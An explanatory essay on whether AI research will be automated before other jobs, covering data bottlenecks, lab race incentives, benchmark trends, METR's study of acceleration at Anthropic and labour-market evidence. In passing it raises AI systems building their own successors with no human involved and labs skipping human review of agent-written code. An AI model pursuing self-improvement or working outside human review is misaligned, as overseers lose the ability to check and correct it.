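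Five billion dollars is a lot, but AI companies already spend billions a year on data from outside suppliers, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. If each worked 1,000 hours, the total would be around $15 million. Because a lab can buy records of jobs it doesn't do itself, its head start in automating AI research may be only a year or two.

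But money doesn't always produce the data quickly. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that this work depends heavily on human experts and that hurrying it produces "slop". His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to design some of its tasks, and the supply of them is limited. AI labs employ many of the experts they need for AI research, though those experts don't always have time to spare.

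The labs lack some data on their own work too. Forethought notes that they have plenty of code but far fewer examples of good research taste. If models keep generalising poorly from their practice tasks, a lab might have to create data for most parts of a researcher's job, perhaps by recording people's screens. Reed told Transformer that much of the knowledge in AI research is in people's heads, or depends on studies that nobody has run yet. Better records are therefore a stronger reason to expect early automation of coding than of the whole job.

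### Can AI research solve the data problem for everything else?

In an article published in September 2026, Forethought says it expects AI to take over AI research first, then improve rapidly inside data centres, and then learn the rest of the economy's jobs. The article replies to people who think a shortage of data will stop AI from spreading quickly from research to other work. Today's methods might need millions of examples of each job, but Forethought expects automated researchers to replace them, before AI learns those other jobs, with a method that needs no more examples than a person does.

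Forethought argues that learning methods transfer well between fields, even though trained models don't, so a method invented on coding problems could also work in an insurance office. Google DeepMind used the method behind its AlphaZero system to master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. If a method learned as efficiently as a person, collecting examples for it would be fast. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

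Employers might refuse to hand over their records. Many companies' private data sets them apart, and an AI trained on it could end up working for their competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay enough to overcome this, or train a separate model for each customer's exclusive use. It also gives an example where bargaining fails. Three companies in the sandwich industry each make $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry's profits would rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sold, profits would be $5, and the third company could take $4 of that because it would own the one thing the AI still lacked. The two that sold would share the remaining $1, less than they made before, so each company would rather be the one that holds out. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is, and expects competition to overcome most resistance.

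Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre, human or artificial, could tell whether a new learning method works on jobs they have no access to. They would have to rely on tests, which can mislead even in coding. He cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that passed automatic grading on SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. He also thinks some of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows which product customers will prefer until someone offers it to them.

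Both sides describe AI research being automated before most other work, but they disagree about how long the rest would take to follow. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the burst of progress in the data centre. Reed expects AI to be put to work slowly, in one industry after another.

Forethought also concedes that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, which is a bigger problem for the claim that research will be automated early. A job with good records and no need for research taste could be automated first, while labs are still working out how to teach AI systems judgement. Even when AI systems alone could make as much progress as a lab's human researchers alone, Forethought expects people to keep doing the parts for which there is little data, so some researchers would still have jobs.

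### Will the staff go along with it?

Events at Meta suggest that some employees at AI companies accept automation less readily than *AI development as the first fully-automated job* claims. In April 2026 Meta announced that it was recording employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI. It told staff that its models were already good at research and coding but still struggled with things like dropdown menus. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), more than 1,800 employees signed a petition to end the programme. They worried about passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that they were training their replacements. Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could access the recordings, including private conversations.

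The fear of replacement was understandable, since Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce (The Straits Times, *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy*, 2026). But most people at Meta don't do AI research, and many of the complaints were about surveillance, which people can object to without minding automation. Anthropic's staff use agents heavily and have mixed feelings about it. One employee told the company that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

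Researchers at an AI lab probably have more to gain from automation than claims clerks do. Many own shares in the company, and for now AI agents make them more productive without replacing them. Their attitude toward automation could change once labs start laying them off.

### The race and the next model

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be its use to speed up AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Faster research is worth more to a lab than the wages it saves, so salaries alone don't explain this ambition.

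Suppose a lab pays 1,000 researchers $1 million each, and its next model will bring in an extra $400 million a month. AI agents that help the lab release the model three months sooner are worth $1.2 billion, more than its $1 billion research payroll, even if it doesn't dismiss anyone. An insurer has no similar reason to hurry, because settling claims faster may please its customers but doesn't produce a better AI agent for handling claims.

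Competition also pushes labs to automate their research. If agents let every lab release its model three months sooner, no lab gains a lead, but a lab that stopped using them would fall behind.

This motive applies only to agents that speed research up. An agent that did a researcher's work at the same pace would only save a salary. So at first the race is mainly a reason to give researchers more agents, and it becomes a reason to replace them only if people become the slowest part of the process. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if staff can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it, and a lab in a hurry would then be tempted to skip human review.

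Reed thinks the industry has already narrowed its aim from general intelligence to coding and AI research. According to *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding*, the industry is small and can't have many priorities, which is why it produced hardly any competent agents in 2025 except coding agents. If so, AI may do some jobs badly because nobody has tried very hard to automate them, not because they are harder than research.

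OpenAI narrowed its focus in March 2026, largely for commercial reasons. It closed its video app, Sora, and told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) links the change to the shortage of computing power, a possible stock market listing and pressure from Anthropic. OpenAI's executives called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call", according to Quartz. Coding agents sell well, so a company with no interest in automating its own research might have made the same choice. Business customers also want help with ordinary office work, which diverts a lab's attention from research.

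Training models mainly for research affects the order in which jobs are automated only if skill at coding and research doesn't carry over to other work. Reed expects that it won't, since he thinks models become good at what they practise and not much else. If he is wrong, a lab that trained its models only for research would also make them better at office work, and the two kinds of job might be automated at about the same time.

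### What each cause predicts

Nearly all of these causes make early automation of AI research more likely, so we can't tell from AI research alone which one matters most. Jobs that share only some of its features are more informative.

| Cause | Jobs it would put early | Jobs it gives no reason to expect early |
|---|---|---|
| High pay | Quantitative finance, senior legal work | Advertising copy |
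| High returns to ability | Mathematics, theoretical physics | Advertising copy |
| Tolerance for error | Advertising copy, the search for drug candidates | Senior legal work |
| Inside knowledge | Software and AI research alone | All the others |
| The race and the next model | AI research and work that feeds into it, such as chip design | Most office work |

Senior lawyers are expensive, and a mistake in a contract can cost a client millions, so if AI replaced them early, that would be evidence that high pay drives early automation and tolerance for error doesn't. University mathematicians earn far less than quantitative traders, so if AI replaced the mathematicians first, ability would look more important than pay. Copywriters earn even less, but an advertiser can try 100 versions of an advert and keep the one that gets the most clicks, so replacing copywriters early would suggest that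 tolerance for error matters more than pay.

Other factors could explain the results of each of these tests. Labs have reason to train models on mathematics regardless of how much ability matters there, because a computer can check many of the answers and a famous proof is good publicity. The large amount of advertising copy on the internet could explain early automation of copywriting just as well as tolerance for error does. Software developers outside the labs might lose their jobs early because AI companies understand software, or because public code is plentiful and easy to test.

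Quantitative finance may be the most useful comparison. It pays extremely well, it rewards reasoning, and a trading firm can test many bad ideas on past prices without losing money. Based on pay, returns to ability and tolerance for error, it should be automated at about the same time as AI research. But trading firms guard their records, and better trading does little for a lab's next model. If AI research were automated years earlier, the labs' inside knowledge of their own work or the race between them would be a more likely explanation than those three factors. The comparison would be weaker if trading firms built their own agents, because they also have skilled programmers and detailed records of their work.

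OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers for examples of their work, which makes banking a good test of the data argument. If agents soon become much better at building financial models but not at similar work for which nobody has bought examples, missing data was probably the main obstacle. In that case, a lab could automate almost any remote job sooner by paying for records of it.

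## In what order is automation happening?

Offices have now used AI agents long enough for us to compare the order in which jobs are changing with the order people expected. AI researchers once expected their own job to be automated later than almost any other.

### What experts expected

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences about when unaided machines would be able to do certain jobs better and more cheaply than people (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2018). In the median forecasts, machines had an even chance of reaching that point for truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031, surgery by 2053 and AI research by around 2100. Surgery was therefore forecast to be automated about half a century before AI research, the opposite of the order that the argument from tolerance for error implies.

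The survey doesn't show where AI research falls among remote jobs, because the other three jobs it covered all involve physical work. The dates also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues got a median of 45 years when they asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but about 120 years when they asked about machines doing every job. Since jobs are made up of tasks, the two answers should be close.

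Later rounds of the survey gave earlier dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for automating every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for automating every job moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 respondents also thought an AI would probably be able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028. They therefore expected AI to do parts of AI research within five years, but expected the automation of all jobs to take almost a century.

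Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI research to be automated far sooner. In May 2026 he put the chance at 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He argues that AI research mostly consists of making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that radical ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, are rare. An AI that never had such an idea could still advance the field, though more slowly.

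The table shows some of the test results that Clark cites.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench) | about 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, 2026 |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Building systems for machine learning contests (MLE-bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
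| Speeding up the training of a small model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

A person would need four to eight hours to make the training code in the last row run four times as fast. People were still better than agents at post-training small models, where the best agents scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for the versions the models' own developers had tuned.

A computer can score all of these tasks, so they show most clearly that AI can do the parts of research that are easy to check. Clark says it isn't yet clear how much research AI can automate beyond the engineering. His evidence also applies to other jobs, because an AI that can fix 94% of the problems in a software test threatens developers outside the labs as much as it threatens research engineers.

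### How far AI research has got

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, the company's agents together ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

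OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's six categories of research work. In January the agents mostly wrote code for experiments and infrastructure. By August they were doing more work in every category, especially giving technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

That share would be small even if agents made many of the decisions, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A decision to drop a project might take one sentence, while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. But people at OpenAI still set research priorities and often step in during longer tasks, so agents probably aren't making many of the big decisions.

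Udinmwen reports that by November the agents were completing, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. The agents are better at routine monitoring than at some of the hard programming that labs pay so much for. This counts against Clark's suggestion that AI can already automate perhaps all of AI engineering.

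*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these records of real work with forecasts based on benchmarks. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that by September the best models should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length agents managed inside OpenAI and 177 times the length they managed inside Google, which works out at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively.

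The gap may exist partly because some of the researchers' requests are impossible. Suppose one request in five is impossible, perhaps because the data it needs don't exist. An agent that did everything possible would succeed 80% of the time, and a slightly worse one would fall short of 80% at every task length. Naam discusses this objection, and also the possibility that Anthropic's agents are far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. Even so, a lab that wants to stop supervising its agents has to deal with all the requests its researchers make, including the impossible ones.

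Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the agent or contribute something. The company's internal measure of its models' abilities had kept rising at its usual rate, and it reported no significant speed-up. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, since AI could be an important reason why progress kept up its old pace. But the October account is stronger evidence because it includes figures, while Kavukcuoglu's statement was a remark in an interview.

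### Is Anthropic further ahead?

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent months studying how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as over the previous twelve months, according to Cotra's summary of the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted.

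The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

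Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Better methods are only one source of progress, along with more computing power for training. For models to improve twice as fast overall, researchers might have to find better methods two to three times as fast. They also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better methods, the rate of discovery is proportional to

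√(*L* × *C*)

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *C* the computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times.

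Even a twelvefold speed-up wouldn't mean that AI had fully automated the job. If agents take over a share *s* of a researcher's work and the rest takes as long as before, the researcher can do 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. A twelvefold gain therefore means that agents do about 92% of what the researcher used to do, and the lab still needs somebody for the other 8%. But if AI is doing 92% of the work of AI research, few other office jobs can be as close to full automation.

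Self-reports of this kind have been badly wrong before. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. The tools are much better now, so a slowdown at Anthropic is very unlikely, but people may be no better at judging how much the tools help.

METR also tests publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's best-known measure, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Clark notes that the task length at which models succeed half the time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. The November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement.

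Models did well at coding but badly at judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is a regular part of AI research, so failing at it is a serious shortcoming, although METR's staff may be unusually strict about work in their own speciality.

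Choosing between research ideas may be easier for AI than producing them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A lab could use such systems to rank proposals, but someone would still have to come up with good ones.

### What has happened in other occupations

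An occupation can use AI heavily without losing jobs. Even when translators just correct machine-written drafts, their jobs disappear only if agencies need fewer translators for the work they have, and the losses may take years to show up in employment records.

Software developers are among the heaviest users of AI. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools every day, and a statement from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generated half of Google's new code. There are also signs that developers are losing jobs, at least at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. They found that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of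 older developers had not fallen.

AI may not explain the whole decline, because technology companies had overhired during the pandemic and interest rates had risen. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen therefore compared jobs within the same companies. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell by about 13% relative to those in the least exposed. The same pattern appeared in customer service, which had no comparable hiring boom.

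Companies have made their boldest claims about replacing people with AI in customer service. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer chats in its first month, the work of 700 people. The next year its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had let him cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Some of the staff who left support moved to other jobs in the company. Both firms had a reason to boast, since Salesforce sells such agents and Klarna was preparing to list its shares.

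Machine translation was reducing the demand for translators well before ChatGPT. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions where people took up Google Translate at different rates. They estimated that without Google Translate, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. Most of these jobs were never created, so a count of layoffs would not include them.

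Freelance writing, including much of the copy used in marketing, changed faster. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied job postings on a large freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing had fallen about 30%, and postings for software development about 21%, compared with postings for work that AI could do little of. Clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, whereas a company has to dismiss employees or wait for them to leave, so changes in freelance markets are probably an early sign of what will happen to salaried jobs.

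AI has automated many tasks in finance and law, but there is less sign of lost jobs. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, said in early 2025 that AI could draft 95% of the prospectus for a stock market listing in minutes, work that had once taken six people two weeks. He added that the last 5% now mattered most. In American law, 93.4% of the class of 2024 had found work within about ten months of graduating, the highest rate on record. Those graduates took jobs before agents could do much legal work, so the figure is weak evidence about what has happened since.

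Other evidence suggests that few jobs of any kind had been lost by then. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked official records to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support, marketing, financial advice and law. Two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had not changed average earnings or hours by more than a percent or two. But averages across an occupation could hide losses among the youngest workers, and Danish firms may have responded differently from American ones.

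Announced layoffs were also modest. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks them, counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers blamed on AI, less than 5% of the total. Employers can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when it was the cause. Job cuts among AI researchers are also hard to interpret. When Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, it told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

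### Which explanation fits best?

AI research and software development appear to be among the fields where agents do the largest share of tasks. But job losses have come first in customer service, translation, freelance writing and junior programming, not in AI research.

High pay is a poor guide to the second order. Employers began replacing call centre workers before lawyers, although US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2024 put median annual pay at about $43,000 for customer service representatives, $59,000 for translators, $133,000 for software developers and $151,000 for lawyers. Savings per unit of computing power are a better guide, because an AI needs very little computing power to answer a customer's question. Pay does match spending on agents, as OpenAI provides them to its researchers on a scale that no call centre could justify.

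Tolerance for error is a good explanation for why freelance writing is being automated early, because a client who gets a dull product description from an AI can discard it and ask for another. Tolerance for error is a weaker explanation for translation, because clumsy wording is acceptable in some translations, but others, such as the instructions for a medicine, must be exactly right.

Reliability matters in customer service, but checks are cheap. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. An airline can afford a fair number of mistakes of that size. It can also have the chatbot pass difficult cases to a person, which catches some errors before they do harm.

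Based on returns to ability, mathematicians should be affected early. AI has solved open problems that professional mathematicians could not, so the prediction holds for tasks. It's harder to test for jobs, because universities also pay mathematicians to teach, and AI proofs don't reduce the amount of teaching to be done.

The evidence on which tasks are being automated best fits two explanations, the companies' inside knowledge and the race between them. Labs know programming and research better than any other work, and agents are most advanced in those two fields. Within OpenAI, use of its coding agent grew faster in research than in customer support, engineering or legal work. But there is a huge amount of public code, and a computer can test much of it. Either fact could have made AI good at programming even if the labs had no interest in automating their own work.

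### Why are researchers still so well paid?

Automating some of a person's tasks doesn't necessarily make that person less valuable. Ordinary researchers at the leading labs earned around $1 million a year in 2026, even as agents took over more of their tasks. But freelance writers' pay fell. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations on the platform Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less.

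Part of the reason may be that labs want much more research, while an insurer can't choose to have more claims. If ten clerks settle all of an insurer's claims and agents take over 90% of the work, the insurer needs only one of the clerks. If agents take over 90% of the work of ten researchers, the researchers can run ten times as many projects. The lab will want to keep all ten if it has enough good projects and chips to run them. If its chips allow only three times as many projects as before, it needs only three of the researchers.

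AI research could therefore be among the first jobs to have most of its tasks automated but among the later ones to disappear. A shortage of computing power or of ideas worth testing would make the job losses come sooner.

Researchers' pay could rise until shortly before their jobs disappear, so high pay isn't a sign that replacement is far away. While one essential part of a job still needs a person, the people who can do it become more valuable as the rest of the work gets faster. Once an AI can do that part too, a lab has no reason to keep paying people to do it. Pay therefore gives less warning of replacement for researchers than for freelance writers, whose clients buy one finished piece at a time.

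### What nobody has measured

Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that AI companies track more than a dozen measures of how far they have automated their research. They point out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and rarely test how well AI comes up with ideas or decides which to pursue. It is also unclear how much more productive researchers become when AI scores higher on a benchmark.

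Three of their proposed measures would help most in working out the order of automation. The first is the number of researchers a company employs, which Chan and colleagues consider fairly easy to track. The second is how researchers divide their time. If they stopped writing code and spent those hours reviewing agents' work, AI would have automated one task and created another. The third is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of people. If a researcher is paid $1 million and uses $600,000 of agents a year, the median at OpenAI in October, capital already makes up about 38% of the spending on that researcher, before counting the cost of any experiments.

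Each of these measures could mislead if read alone. A lab may hire more researchers because it has raised a lot of money, even while agents take over most of each researcher's work. The capital share would also rise if experiments became more expensive, even if nobody's job changed. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several measures together. They would also like controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI, which would avoid the errors of self-reports but take much more effort.

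Companies may be reluctant to publish such figures because rivals could learn from them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of the figures confidentially to governments, which could release industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets but hide differences between labs. Those differences matter because Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace, while Google DeepMind reports no significant change.

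To tell whether researchers or claims clerks are closer to being replaced, we would need better figures on AI research and similar records from insurers, such as how many claims an agent settles without help and how many hours of human work remain per thousand claims. OpenAI can report that its agents finish 46% of certain tasks unaided because it runs the agents, employs the researchers and keeps the logs. An insurer that buys its agents from one company and its claims software from another may not have all that information in one place.
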